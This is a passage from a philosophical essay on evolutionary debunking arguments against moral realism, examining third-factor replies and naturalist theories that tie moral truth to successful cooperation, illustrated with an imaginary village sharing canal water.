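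Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* objects that this assumes both that there are rights and that they depend on these faculties. Wielenberg cites "wide agreement" about the second assumption. The critic repeats George Santayana's reply to a similar appeal by Bertrand Russell, that such agreement may show little more than the "inevitable and hygienic bias" of one kind of animal. The objection is fair because Wielenberg wants to explain how our beliefs could be true even if selection produced them. He can't use agreement to support his bridge principle unless he can show that selection did not also produce the agreement.

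Knut Skarsaune's bridge principle is that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. Selection made our ancestors enjoy ripe fruit, warmth and the company of their children, and people tend to think that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure usually is good, many of these judgements are true. If it is not, selection has left our judgements badly mistaken, and Skarsaune thinks a realist can accept that.

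The philosopher Kevin Brosnan argues that people who thought they ought to cooperate did so more reliably, and that selection favoured them because cooperating increased their fitness. Cooperation also tends to promote well-being, which Brosnan assumes is morally good to promote. He concludes that the belief that we ought to cooperate is likely to be true. He claims only that evolution gives us no reason to doubt that we have moral knowledge, not that he has shown we have it.

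### Where fitness and value part

These replies work best when the act that raises fitness is also plainly good, as when parents feed their children. They are harder to apply to hostility towards outsiders. Suppose raiders lose one of their own people and kill five in another village, but gain land that saves three of their children from starving. The raid leaves their group with two more people than it would otherwise have had, so selection could favour an eagerness to raid. Across both groups, however, six people died and three were saved. Enoch's principle implies that saving the children was good and that the six deaths were bad. It supports the raiders' belief that the land was worth having, but not their belief that they were right to take it.

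Favouring kin raises a similar problem. Suppose a mother can rescue either her son or two children she doesn't know. Under kin selection, her son has a weight of 1/2 and unrelated children have none, but if survival is good, two lives are presumably worth more than one. She may still be right to save her son, because parents may have special duties to their children, but those duties don't follow from the goodness of survival. So Enoch's principle can explain why we care about the right kinds of things, but not why we would give them the right weights.

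Skarsaune's principle is only that pleasure is *usually* good, so it allows exceptions. But the exceptions will be systematic. Selection made people enjoy their own success and that of their families and allies, so judgements based on enjoyment will tend to go wrong whenever one person's success is another's loss.

Brosnan's version has more trouble with the raid, which is an example of cooperation. The raiders keep their promises to one another and share the danger, and the better they do this, the more people they can kill. In *Survival of Defeat* (2018), Klenk argues that something is not morally good just because it aids cooperation, and mentions the culture of honour in some Mediterranean societies. Brosnan could reply that cooperation promotes well-being when it includes everyone it affects. That is more plausible, but selection also favoured cooperation that leaves some of those people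 out.

Wielenberg's principle has the most attractive implication for the raid. The villagers have the same faculties as the raiders, so they have the same rights, and raiders who deny this are mistaken. But his explanation guarantees only that people's beliefs about their *own* rights are true. The raiders can have these faculties and still think that the villagers have no rights. The explanation also doesn't cover the common belief that newborn babies have rights, since babies do not yet have those faculties.

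| Version | Third factor | Bridge principle | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enoch | Survival and reproduction | Survival is at least somewhat good | How much weight to give different people's survival |
| Wielenberg | The faculties needed to think about rights | Creatures with these faculties have rights | Beliefs about the rights of others |
| Skarsaune | Pleasure and pain | Pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad | Judgements about cases where one person's pleasure harms another |
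| Brosnan | Cooperation | Promoting well-being, as cooperation tends to do, is good | Approval of cooperation against outsiders |

Debunkers can use such errors as evidence. In *Debunking Arguments in Parallel*, Baker-Hytch describes an argument that if evolved moral thinking has produced false beliefs, perhaps including the belief that members of one's own group have greater moral worth, then it is unreliable as a whole. The argument is inadequate as it stands, because our eyes also produce illusions, and we can still rely on them because we have learned when to distrust them. Third-factor realists therefore need some way for people to find and correct their moral errors.

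Reflection can correct more of our moral errors if those errors are independent. Suppose 25 of our moral judgements bear on a question and each has a 0.6 chance of being right. If their errors are independent, most of the judgements will be right about 85 per cent of the time. If the same bias towards our own group distorts them all, consulting 25 is no better than consulting one. In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, McKay (2023) argues that moral reflection can't escape evolutionary influence, because it relies on a prior, evolved grasp of moral properties.

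On a more hopeful view, evolution threatens some moral judgements but leaves others intact. Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, develops this view by borrowing the distinction between folk and theoretical judgements from the natural sciences. Most people naturally think that a moving object will stop unless something keeps pushing it, and physicists had to correct that belief. If theoretical moral judgements could correct our ordinary ones in the same way, realists could explain how we might overcome a bias against outsiders. But physicists could test their theories by experiment, whereas moral theorists have to start from moral judgements, and some of those would already have to be free of the bias.

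### Whether the bridge principle begs the question

Street objects that third-factor realists beg the question in the same way as those who simply insist that pain is bad, by relying on a moral belief that selection would have given us whether or not it was true.

A common answer is that we can't explain the reliability of *any* kind of belief without assuming that some beliefs of that kind are true. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (Klenk, 2017) gives a mathematical example. Someone who wonders whether she is good at mathematics might work out the 42nd decimal of pi and compare her result with the correct digit, 9. The check is useful only if she already has a true mathematical belief about that digit.

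Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, also think the charge comes too early. They imagine a woman who believes in a creator of all things and learns that her belief is a by-product of evolution. She reasons that the creator must be responsible for evolution, and so for her belief. Korman and Locke see nothing wrong with this reasoning at this stage, even though it looks circular. Forbidding her to use her belief assumes that she has already lost her justification for it, which is what the debunker is supposed to show.

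Bhogal agrees that third-factor realists may rely on their moral beliefs, provided the debunker's complaint is that a match between belief and truth would be a coincidence. To find out whether a match is a coincidence, we may assume that it exists and look for an explanation. This is a good defence against that complaint, but it won't reassure someone who doubts her moral beliefs and wants to know whether to keep them, because the explanation assumes they are true.

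Andrew Moon argues that we can sometimes use a suspect faculty to defend its own reliability. In his example, which Klenk retells, a pill ruins the thinking of 95 per cent of the people who take it. Before taking the pill, you learn from a trustworthy scientist that you are among the 5 per cent who are immune. Your memory of this comes from the faculties that the pill threatens, but Moon thinks you may rely on it because it prevents the doubt from arising. A realist might hope to use her bridge principle in the same way.

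Klenk doubts that this works even for the pill. He imagines two users, Anton, who is immune, and Bert, who isn't. The pill might give Bert a vivid false memory of a scientist telling him he was immune, and this memory would seem as trustworthy to Bert as Anton's does to Anton. Neither could then tell from his own memory whether he was immune, though an outside observer could tell who was.

He also argues that realists are worse off than people who take the pill. Those people can trust the scientist's judgement because she has not taken it, but evolution has shaped everyone's moral thinking. They also received her assurance before they took the pill, whereas we have never had moral beliefs that evolution had not already influenced. The realist therefore needs evidence from outside morality, much as someone who doubts her colour vision can rely on her memory of what a doctor told her about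 it.

If true moral beliefs had helped our ancestors survive because they were true, evolutionary biology could give us some assurance about morality without relying on moral beliefs. But Klenk thinks that caring for one's children raised fitness whether or not it was true that one should. He concludes that evolution may be compatible with realism but does not vindicate it. His argument assumes that learning about evolution would undermine our moral beliefs unless we had an answer, which he admits is controversial. If Vavova is right that learning about evolution gives us no reason to think we are mistaken, realists don't need outside evidence.

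### Whether the match is still luck

Bhogal raises a different objection that grants the realist her bridge principle. He argues that two things can match by coincidence even when they have a common explanation. Suppose you and a friend each toss a fair coin at home every day, and the results always agree. Both series of tosses trace back to the Big Bang, but knowing this doesn't make the agreement less surprising. Or suppose a boy throws two balls into the air, and they collide and bounce onto different balconies, where each strikes the high A on a piano. The collision explains both notes, but it is still a coincidence that they are the same.

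The objection distinguishes explaining two events from explaining why they match. The paths of the balls explain why each struck its note. If someone then asks why the notes were the same, we can only describe the paths again. Other patterns have a general explanation as well as a separate one for each event. In the eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. Each birth had its own causes, but natural selection explains the pattern. Boys are more likely to die young, and selection favours roughly equal numbers of males and females at maturity, so it favours a surplus of boys at birth.

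Bhogal thinks third-factor explanations are like the explanation of the two piano notes. On these explanations, we believe we should feed our children because this helps them survive, and feeding them is good because survival is good. A realist who is asked why the belief matches the truth can only repeat both explanations. Bhogal therefore thinks the match is still a coincidence, and that a theory is less credible to the extent that it requires large coincidences.

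This seems too harsh on Enoch's version, which does offer a general explanation. If selection leads us to value what helps us survive, and what helps us survive is good, then we will tend to value good things. We can see this without examining our particular beliefs, just as we can explain why more boys than girls are born without examining particular births. Suppose twenty of our moral beliefs concern different ways of keeping people alive and, before considering Enoch's principle, we think each is as likely to be false as true. If their truth depended on twenty unrelated facts, the chance that all were true would be about one in a million. But if they are all true provided that survival is good, only that one claim has to be true.

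Enoch similarly says that he has replaced many coincidences with one, which is that selection happens to favour something good. He suggests that perhaps evolution could only have favoured survival and reproduction. That may be true of living things, though people might select artificial agents for something else. But even if selection had to favour survival, that would not explain why survival is good. Likewise, the current was bound to carry the drifting sailor to the island, but he still had no reason to think it was Bermuda.

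Korman and Locke offer another case in which a third factor does not justify keeping a belief. Whenever Jack hears that a proton has gone through a cloud chamber, he automatically believes that a streak has appeared there. He then learns that this habit was given to him by a mad neuroscientist who knew no physics but liked the sound of the words "proton" and "streak". The proton is the third factor, since it causes both the streak and, through the habit, Jack's belief, but he should no longer trust a belief formed this way.

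In Korman and Locke's example, Jack could recover his belief if he had independent reason to think that protons leave streaks. The corresponding claim in Enoch's explanation is that survival is good. Selection gave us a habit of moving from "this helps us survive" to "this is good", and it would have done so whether or not the second followed from the first. Enoch's realist therefore needs a reason, independent of that habit, to believe that survival is good. Bhogal notes that Korman and Locke's own theory may not rule out third-factor replies, but their example shows that pointing to a common cause is not enough.

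A third factor is supposed to explain both why we hold a belief and why it is true, but it is hard to find one for the bridge principle itself. Selection may explain why we believe that survival is good. But if this is a basic moral truth, as robust realists understand such truths, no natural fact makes it true, so the belief has no third-factor explanation. If beliefs need one to remain justified, we should give up the principle, and then we can't use it to defend our other moral beliefs. Enoch could say that survival is good only because it makes other good things possible, but the same difficulty would arise for the belief that those things are good.

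A realist can reply that basic moral beliefs do not need an explanation of how they came to match the facts. Many philosophers think that we are entitled to some basic beliefs, such as those about logic, even if we cannot give such an explanation. But if she can say this about the belief that survival is good, she could have said it directly about the belief that cruelty is wrong, and the third factor would have added little to her defence.

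### Whether any values could be defended in this way

Another objection is that third-factor replies are too easy to construct, since people with quite different values could defend those values in the same way. In his discussion of disagreement, Klenk gives the example of a person whose evolved sweet tooth leads her to think eating sweets is morally permissible. She could adopt the bridge principle that sweet-tasting food is the best, and conclude that evolution had led her to the truth.

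Darwin's bees could argue in the same way. They could say that selection favoured workers who thought it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, because the killing served the hive, and that this belief is probably true, since whatever serves the hive is at least somewhat good. If we disagreed with the bees about killing brothers, each side could use its own bridge principle to explain why its beliefs were reliable, and neither explanation would help an impartial judge decide between them.

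Realists can answer that an argument's form is never enough to establish its conclusion. The bees' argument fails because its bridge principle is false, just as a valid proof can fail because of a false premise. This answer is reasonable for a realist who already has good grounds for her own bridge principle, but it also shows why she can't get those grounds from the explanation itself.

The test is not entirely empty, because some sets of values would fail it. People might believe that life is so full of suffering that survival is bad, yet still think, as most people do, that it is good to feed children and cure the sick. If selection gave them these everyday beliefs because acting on them prolongs life, then by their own standards selection has given them mistaken beliefs. Enoch's explanation shows that people who think survival is good are not in this position. Their values are consistent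 with what they know about their origins. That consistency is worth something, but the bees' values are also consistent with what the bees know about their origins.

### What the replies do for the argument from convergence

These explanations protect realism by making selection the cause of our beliefs. A realist who accepts them can't also treat widespread agreement as evidence that there are moral truths. An antirealist can accept everything Enoch says about how we evolved to approve of things like sharing food. She denies only that survival is good independently of our attitudes, and robust realists themselves hold that this kind of goodness would have no effect on what anyone believes. The agreement is therefore equally likely whether or not survival is good in that way, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for the ten societies that repay favours.

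A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but it is evidence that one is coming because low pressure explains both. Agreement can be evidence in the same way, provided we already accept Enoch's bridge principle. Suppose a custom has a 0.5 chance of helping people survive, and societies would converge on it with a probability of 0.6 if it helps and 0.2 if it does not. Learning that they have converged should raise our confidence that it helps from 0.5 to 0.75. Someone who accepts Enoch's principle should then also be more confident that the custom is at least somewhat good.

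But the convergence does not support the principle itself. Someone who thought the principle as likely to be false as true should still think so after learning about the custom, because whether it is true does not affect which customs spread. We can check barometers because we have seen many storms follow a fall in pressure, but nobody has observed goodness separately from the moral judgements in question. Even for people who accept the principle, agreement shows only that a custom is good in one respect. If most societies had approved of raiding their neighbours, that would be evidence that raiding helped the raiders survive and so, according to the principle, that there was something good about it.

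Agreement might still help the realist indirectly. Folke Tersman, whose argument Klenk discusses in the same paper, thinks that a bridge principle must be supported by the moral beliefs that the realist wants to defend. He argues that a third-factor reply is plausible only if those beliefs include a "sufficiently varied and rich" set of claims that are free of radical disagreement, meaning disagreement that would remain even if nobody had made a mistake. Platitudes that everyone accepts would not be enough. On this view, wider agreement about substantive moral questions makes realism easier to defend.

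Klenk replies that if some of our moral beliefs support the bridge principle, adding controversial ones to the set can't take that support away. This is true of valid deduction, but new information can often weaken other kinds of support. In an example from Korman and Locke, the fact that all past ravens were black supports the belief that the next one will be black, but not if we also know that it will come from an experiment on the genes that control ravens' colour. Similarly, a principle that seems well supported by our shared beliefs may seem less so once we learn that careful people reject other beliefs we thought equally obvious.

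Klenk also argues that recent ethnographic findings make the damaging kind of disagreement implausible. Curry and colleagues' survey gives him some support. But the societies differed over property and probably over which duties came first, so it is doubtful that their agreement is as varied and rich as Tersman requires. Agreement that met his standard would remove one objection to the bridge principle. A realist would still need some other reason to believe the principle, because selection could have led people everywhere to think that survival is good whether or not it is.

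## Whether moral facts are facts about successful cooperation

Unlike realists who rely on a third factor, naturalist realists can hope to use convergence as evidence, because the moral facts they posit affect how people's lives go. If some norms make cooperation work better, separate societies might notice this, or prosper by following those norms without noticing. The correctness of the norms would then partly explain why the societies agree.

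Few naturalists have tried to connect morality with evolution so directly. Bloomfield (2023), in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, traces their caution to 1903, when the philosopher G. E. Moore attacked Herbert Spencer for equating "better" with "more evolved". Bloomfield counts Richard Boyd among the exceptions, along with Sterelny and Fraser.

### Near-optimal norms

Sterelny and Fraser begin by arguing that once human social life became complex enough, people could no longer settle case by case who should do which work or who owned what. Habits became expectations, and people resented anyone who violated them. People also chose their partners by reputation, and often the most reliable way to seem honest was to be honest. In their account, selection therefore favoured people who could recognise what makes cooperation succeed and who cared about it.

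There are objective facts about what makes cooperation beneficial. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, whom Sterelny and Fraser cite, identified general conditions that help groups solve problems in which everyone gains if all contribute but each would rather leave the work to others. Some stable norms also bring larger gains than others, as in the division game. Sterelny and Fraser therefore identify moral truths with maxims from near-optimal packages of norms, whose gains are "appropriately distributed, and hence stable".

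They speak of packages, and don't expect to match each moral norm with its own fact about cooperation, because norms work together. A rule that everyone must help clean a canal achieves little without some rule for dealing with people who stay home.

People might find the better norms in several ways. Children notice how their behaviour makes others feel, and humans have a long history of selection for emotions that support cooperation. In a mixed society, adults can see how people with different norms live, such as whether they have friends to rely on or spend their lives in feuds. Communities whose norms keep the peace also tend to do better than those with severe internal conflict. All these processes can go wrong, but Sterelny and Fraser think they give better norms some tendency to spread.

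Sterelny and Fraser's main example is the maxim against cruelty. They think crowds no longer gather to enjoy public executions partly because people accepted this maxim, and that people accepted it because it is true. They conjecture that if cooperation had been possible only with wide support for cruel punishment, we would have felt differently about cruelty. Robust realists can't say that our moral attitudes depend on the moral facts in this way. But Sterelny and Fraser do not trace the history of this or any other maxim, so the example illustrates their theory more than it supports it.

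### Ancient astronomy as a model

Sterelny and Fraser call a belief a "fuel for success" if it helps people because it represents the world accurately. The belief has to help with many different projects, since a false belief can be useful in one situation by luck.

Their model is the astronomy of the ancient Mediterranean. In about AD 200, almost all of people's general beliefs about the heavens were wrong. For example, they thought the sun and moon were planets and the Earth was not. Yet they could recognise particular stars, navigate by them and tell the time and season from the sky. If the length of the day had been related to the seasons differently, they would have noticed and acted differently. By contrast, burning witches did not prevent crop failures, and no detail of the theory of witchcraft made any practical difference.

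Other beliefs fall in between. Some Amazonian peoples forbid pregnant women to eat fish that prey on other fish. The rule protects the women because toxins build up along the food chain. Sterelny and Fraser would give the belief more credit if it also helped people recognise the same toxins in other foods.

They think moral beliefs are more like ancient astronomy. Someone who can tell fair people from cheats will choose better partners whatever she is trying to do. She can also improve her family, club or workplace by following good norms and confronting people who don't do their share, even if she can't change the wider society.

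Philip Kitcher has pointed out that a physicist who recognises a particle's track at a glance can also explain why such tracks are evidence of particles, whereas people who judge an act wrong usually have no comparable theory. Sterelny and Fraser answer that biologists after Linnaeus classified organisms quite reliably long before anyone could use common descent to explain why their methods worked.

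Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality, because norms also have uses that don't depend on truth. In a community where men and women avoid each other, a man who talks to women will seem strange and unpredictable, so he has a reason to conform. His neighbours may also expect him to believe that the rule is right. Ancient sailors, by contrast, were under much less pressure to share one another's mistakes about the stars. Powerful people also influence moral opinion for their own benefit, and Sterelny and Fraser suggest that norms may have tracked the conditions of cooperation better among egalitarian foragers than in the first states.

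A norm could be widespread because it improves cooperation, because individuals benefit from conforming to it, or because it suits elites everywhere. If moral facts are facts about successful cooperation, agreement on a norm is evidence of moral truth only in the first case. A realist therefore has to find out why a norm spread before citing its prevalence as support for realism.

### Four related theories

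In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) identifies moral rightness with what is rational from a social point of view, meaning what people would approve of if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. He argues that facts about what ought to be can explain events, as when a roof collapses under snow because its rafters were thinner than they ought to have been. Similarly, a society that disregards the interests of some group is liable to unrest. Morale may fall and authority may weaken even while everyone still believes the society is just. If the group can organise, it may win concessions that bring the society's norms closer to what is socially rational.

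Railton expects this pressure to produce early and stable agreement where nearly everyone has similar interests and can harm everyone else, as with violence, theft and broken promises. He expects slower and less stable progress where power is unequal, as with slavery, caste, the position of women and duties to strangers. The survey of sixty societies fits this pattern, since respect for property was common but property sometimes included people. But the models of selection in which moral truth plays no part lead us to expect much the same pattern, so the survey does not favour Railton's view over antirealism.

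Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, identifies moral goodness with a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as health, friendship and control over one's own life. These goods tend to support one another, and the cluster also includes the arrangements that hold them together, such as mutual respect and democracy. People learn from experience what belongs in the cluster. For example, they could not have learned what democracy contributes before there were any democracies. If Boyd is right, we should expect moral agreement to grow as societies try different ways of living, but not to exist from the start.

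In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp wants to keep moral realism while explaining why moral judgements guide action. On his "society-centred" theory, the true moral code for a society is roughly the one that would best meet its needs, such as survival and cooperation among its members. *Darwinism and Moral Realism* describes how Copp uses this theory to answer Street's dilemma. He accepts that selection favoured moral beliefs for their effects on behaviour, but argues that they would still "quasi-track" the truth, because codes that helped societies meet their needs would tend to be close to the true ones.

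Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) treats ethics as a technology people invented to deal with failures of altruism. These failures occur when someone ignores the needs of those she lives with, and they lead to conflict. Ethical codes make progress when they remedy more of them. For Kitcher, ethical truths are the claims that would survive continued progress, so he explains truth in terms of progress rather than the reverse.

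| Theory | What makes a norm right | Is this independent of attitudes? | What convergence to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterelny and Fraser | It belongs to a near-optimal package for cooperation | Yes, though it depends on what people are like | Agreement on broad maxims, with details that vary by way of life |
| Railton | It serves everyone's interests, counted equally | Yes for actual attitudes, less clearly for fully informed ones | Early agreement on theft and violence, later and less stable agreement on hierarchy |
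| Boyd | It promotes a cluster of mutually supporting goods | Yes, though it depends on human needs | Gradual agreement as societies gain experience |
| Copp | It belongs to the code that best meets the society's needs | Yes, but it can differ between societies | Agreement between societies with similar needs |
| Kitcher | It remedies failures of altruism and would survive further progress | Only in part, since there are no moral facts prior to the practice | Agreement on broad rules, with possible lasting differences elsewhere |

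Whether all of these theories are realist depends on how realism is defined. *Moral Realism* (2014), an essay with the same title as Railton's, counts views as realist even if they hold that moral facts reflect social practice, provided the views aim to describe what those facts actually are. The narrower definition used here excludes Kitcher's theory. Railton's theory satisfies it, but may not satisfy Horn's stricter condition, because Railton explains a person's interests by what she would want for herself if she were fully informed.

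### Two ways to share water

In an imaginary village, twenty families irrigate their fields from one canal. Ten live upstream and ten downstream, and they all have to help clear the canal each spring. If they stop cooperating, the upstream families can still dig short ditches from the river, but the downstream families get very little water. The village is choosing between a rule that lets upstream families take what they want first and a rule that gives every family an equal turn. The table shows the yearly harvest in sacks of grain.

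| Arrangement | Each upstream family | Each downstream family | One family of each kind together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Upstream first | 44 | 12 | 56 |
| Equal turns | 30 | 24 | 54 |

The upstream-first rule produces slightly more grain because the water travels a shorter route and less of it seeps away. Like the exchange between the peasant and the landlord, either rule can be stable if the villagers expect to farm there for many years.

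Sterelny and Fraser's answer depends on what "appropriately distributed" means. If it means only that everyone gains enough to go on cooperating, both rules qualify, and upstream-first brings a slightly larger total gain. But they also say that good norms are robust. Suppose a landslide makes the canal harder to clear, and the extra work is equivalent to losing five sacks a year for each family. Under upstream-first, a downstream family would be left with 7 sacks, less than the 8 it could get without cooperating, so it would stop helping. Under equal turns, everyone would still gain. That is a reason to call equal turns right, but not a very strong one, because the upstream families could restore cooperation by giving up a little more water, without sharing equally.

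Railton would ask whose interests each rule serves. If every sack were equally important, upstream-first would be right by 56 to 54. But suppose each family needs 15 sacks to feed itself and sells the rest. Equal turns would save ten families from hunger, while the upstream families would lose only grain they could have sold. On these assumptions equal turns is right, and would be right even if the downstream families were sure to put up with hunger. Railton admits that his sketch is too general to settle whether social rationality is only a matter of maximising the satisfaction of interests or also depends on how that satisfaction is distributed.

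On Boyd's theory, taking equal turns is probably right because families that don't depend on their neighbours' favour have more control over their lives, and the villagers are more likely to respect and help one another. If taking turns led to constant fights at the sluice gates, the answer might change.

For Copp, which rule is correct depends on what the village needs. Both rules keep it going, and equal turns is better if hunger threatens to divide it. But upstream-first might be correct if only the upstream families could defend the village against raiders and they would leave rather than take turns.

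Kitcher would favour equal turns because, under the upstream-first rule, people with grain to sell ignore the hunger of people they work beside every spring. Even if the downstream families never rebelled, the rule would leave this failure of altruism in place.

### Injustice that lasts

Upstream-first is a mild case of a general problem. If moral facts are facts about successful cooperation, caste and slavery may seem to count as right, because people can cooperate under them for generations. Railton himself notes that plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

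Sterelny and Fraser reply that norms of this kind are tools of exploitation, and that good norms are fair enough to give "almost everyone" an incentive to go on cooperating. But "almost everyone" can exclude an exploited minority. If 95 families in a village of a hundred benefit from forcing the other five to do dangerous work, almost everyone has an incentive to continue. Even the five may have an incentive if the others would treat them worse for refusing. Sterelny and Fraser could say that such gains are not *appropriately* distributed, but they would need an account of fair distribution that goes beyond what keeps a system stable.

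Railton has a better reply because he doesn't identify rightness with stability. Slavery disregards the slaves' interests, so it is wrong however long it lasts. He also says that a norm isn't right merely because social pressure produced it. But unrest depends on people's power to resist as well as on how badly others treat them. Children and future generations can't organise, and Railton admits that explaining any pressure on their behalf requires understanding how other people come to care about their interests.

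Cooperation for war raises the same problem between groups. If a strong tribe works together to seize a weak neighbour's land, its norms may serve its own members very well. Sterelny and Fraser could answer that both tribes would gain more from trade, but the stronger tribe will not always do so. Railton extends equal concern across borders, so on his view the attack is wrong. He thinks there is pressure towards better norms between societies too, because they can threaten and obstruct one another. That pressure helps to explain why people accept rules against aggression more widely than duties to share wealth with foreigners, but a neighbour too weak to resist exerts little of it.

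Anyone who argues from convergence to naturalist realism faces a dilemma. If right norms are simply those that sustain cooperation, it is easy to explain why separate societies would find them, but some of those norms will be unjust. Requiring that right norms also give everyone's interests equal weight rules out the unjust ones, but leaves much less reason to expect that selection or social pressure would lead people to the right norms.

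### Adaptive rules as moral truths

In *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law*, Faria and Campos (2021) choose the side of this dilemma on which success determines truth. They draw on Aristotle and Aquinas to argue that something is good if it fulfils its natural function. They think the function of moral rules is to help groups survive and reproduce, so rules that do this are objectively true. The true rules can differ from group to group, just as, on their reading of Aristotle, the best constitution differs from city to city.

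Faria and Campos use the Nuer and the Dinka, neighbouring African peoples with similar genes and environments, to show how much culture matters. Differences in their marriage institutions allowed the Nuer to raise larger fighting forces and expand at the Dinka's expense. On Faria and Campos's theory, this success would seem to be evidence that the Nuer's institutions were morally better. They accept a similar conclusion about equality, writing that if treating all groups equally would cause a society to lose out to its rivals, then universal egalitarianism "cannot be true".

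An obvious objection is that rape and genocide can also be adaptive. Faria and Campos reply that they rarely are. They argue that a rapist cheats by breaking his own group's rules, that mass rape in war may create a hostile new population, and that groups often gain more from depending on one another than from destroying one another. They concede the "uncomfortable possibility" that acts we find unacceptable may sometimes be adaptive. Even where their reply succeeds, it gives the wrong reason for condemning these acts, because genocide would still be wrong if the victims were of no use to their killers.

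The appeal to function doesn't help either. If we know what a thumbscrew is for, we can tell a good one from a bad one, but we still don't know whether anyone should use it. Sterelny and Fraser avoid some of these difficulties because by success they mean people's ability to advance their interests, which they distinguish from reproductive fitness.

Faria and Campos's theory also makes convergence useless as evidence. If "true" means "adaptive", the hypothesis that selection favours true norms is the same as the hypothesis that it favours adaptive ones, so finding the same adaptive norm in many societies can't support one over the other.

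### More than one good package

Sterelny and Fraser accept that there is no single best set of norms, because what works depends on a group's size, its diversity and how its members make a living. Railton likewise doubts that any one set of norms suits all societies and all times. This need not lead to relativism, because what works can depend on a group's circumstances without depending on anyone's opinion, just as the right dose of a medicine depends on the patient's weight.

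The charge is harder to answer when two packages would do equally well in the same conditions. It doesn't matter whether the villagers clear the canal in March or April, as long as they all choose the same month. But the choice between upstream-first and equal turns determines who goes hungry. If a theory ranks those rules equally, a downstream family that asks which one is just gets no answer. A naturalist could accept that some moral questions have no answer, and Railton leaves open whether every moral judgement is either true or false. But realists who cite convergence usually have more definite truths in mind.

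Moral truth might also vary between species. Harms (2000) argues in *Adaptation and moral realism* that if morality is an adaptation, moral signals have objective truth conditions, but only relative to the species whose history shaped them. On this view, Darwin's intelligent bees could be right, by bee standards, that they ought to kill their brothers. This is compatible with realism as defined here, since what keeps a hive going does not depend on what bees think. But it is far from what Cobbe wanted, and agreement between human societies would not be evidence about what other species ought to do.

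A related question is what would have been right if human beings had been different. Parra Leal mentions the objection that Copp's theory is untenable because it can't support counterfactuals. Sterelny and Fraser's example of cruelty illustrates the difficulty. They need our attitude to cruelty to depend on what sustains cooperation, since otherwise it would not track anything. But if cruel punishment had been necessary for cooperation, their theory seems to imply that it would have been right, not merely that people would have approved of it. They allow that in such a world it might be appropriate to enjoy the suffering of people who deserve it. Someone who thinks cruelty would be wrong in any world will take this as a reason to reject the theory.

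### The farmer who can cheat

Suppose the villagers adopt equal turns, and one farmer sees that he could open a gate at night. He would gain three sacks of grain if nobody noticed. If he were caught, which has a one in ten chance of happening, he would gain nothing and lose twelve sacks as a penalty. On average he would gain 1.5 sacks each time, so the rule's benefit to the village gives him no selfish reason to obey it.

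Sterelny and Fraser agree that morality will sometimes go against a person's interests. They think that because honesty usually benefits the honest person, selection gave us moral commitments that we don't reconsider on every occasion. This may explain why most farmers would leave the gate shut, but it doesn't give a farmer who lacks the commitment a reason to do so.

Railton thinks no theory can promise a reason to be just to David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can admit that his attitude is unjust and ask, "But what is that to me?" Railton says the knave understands justice perfectly well but doesn't care about it. Moral requirements still apply to him, much as logical ones apply to a person who has confused her memories of two old acquaintances and so holds contradictory beliefs about one of them. She has made a mistake, even though she may have no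 reason to spend time finding it.

Because Railton's moral truths concern everyone's interests, he can say that the farmer acts wrongly even if cheating serves the farmer's own ends. This is much harder for Arvan to say, because he identifies moral truth with enlightened self-interest. Railton adds that we should arrange society so that acting morally is more often in a person's own interest, instead of trying to prove that it is in everyone's. In this village, that might mean putting a lock on the gate. The advice is sensible, but many people believe that if an act is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, regardless of what they want. If they are right about what "wrong" means, Railton's facts are not facts about wrongness.

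### Whether an antirealist could accept all of this

In *Morality and evolution 2* (Evolving Thoughts, 2014), the philosopher of biology John Wilkins comments on a draft of Sterelny and Fraser's article. He agrees that selection can track facts about cooperation, but thinks these are instrumental facts about how to achieve certain ends. A society that values cooperation will do better at science, engineering and trade than one in which people live only for themselves. Wilkins considers this a fact about human survival, which he says is not good by definition, since it may be better to die with dignity than to live without it. He also distinguishes explaining a moral rule from justifying it, since the usefulness of the golden rule may explain why people follow it without showing that they should.

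Sterelny and Fraser could say that they are concerned with how well people live together, not with bare survival. But Wilkins could ask the same question about living well together, as Moore did about any natural property. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* uses pleasure to illustrate Moore's argument. A competent speaker can sensibly ask whether what is pleasant is good, so "good" can't mean "pleasant". Boyd and other naturalists reply that two words can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Railton accepts that nobody can prove a definition of this kind. He offers his own as a proposal to reform how we use the words it defines, and asks us to judge it by whether it keeps their role in guiding action and helps to explain what people do.

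However, chemists found only one substance that explained how water behaves, whereas several natural properties are candidates for moral rightness. Railton could agree with Faria and Campos about every harvest in the village, which families would stop cooperating and when, and how many children would survive under each rule. They could still disagree about which rule was right, and no further observation of the village would settle it. If naturalists can accept all the same facts and disagree about which of them are moral, an antirealist can accept them too and say that none are. Kitcher comes close to this, since he accepts much of Sterelny and Fraser's history of morality, but they describe him as having no serious commitment to moral facts.

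Naturalists can reply that disputes about what belongs to a class don't show that the class is empty. In 2006 astronomers agreed about Pluto's orbit and approximate size and voted that it was not a planet, but nobody concluded that there were no planets. We also keep some words after finding that our beliefs about the things they name were badly wrong. Physicists kept the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they had split atoms. In other cases we conclude that the things don't exist, as nearly everyone now has about witches.

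Sterelny and Fraser discuss deciding such cases by asking whether anything in the world fits the central beliefs that people associate with a word. They acknowledge that if one of our central beliefs about moral norms is that they give everyone an overriding reason to obey, regardless of what people want, the method implies that there are no moral facts, though there might be "quasi-moral" ones. They think the method rejects too many ordinary ideas, since it might also imply that ancient people knew nothing about the stars.

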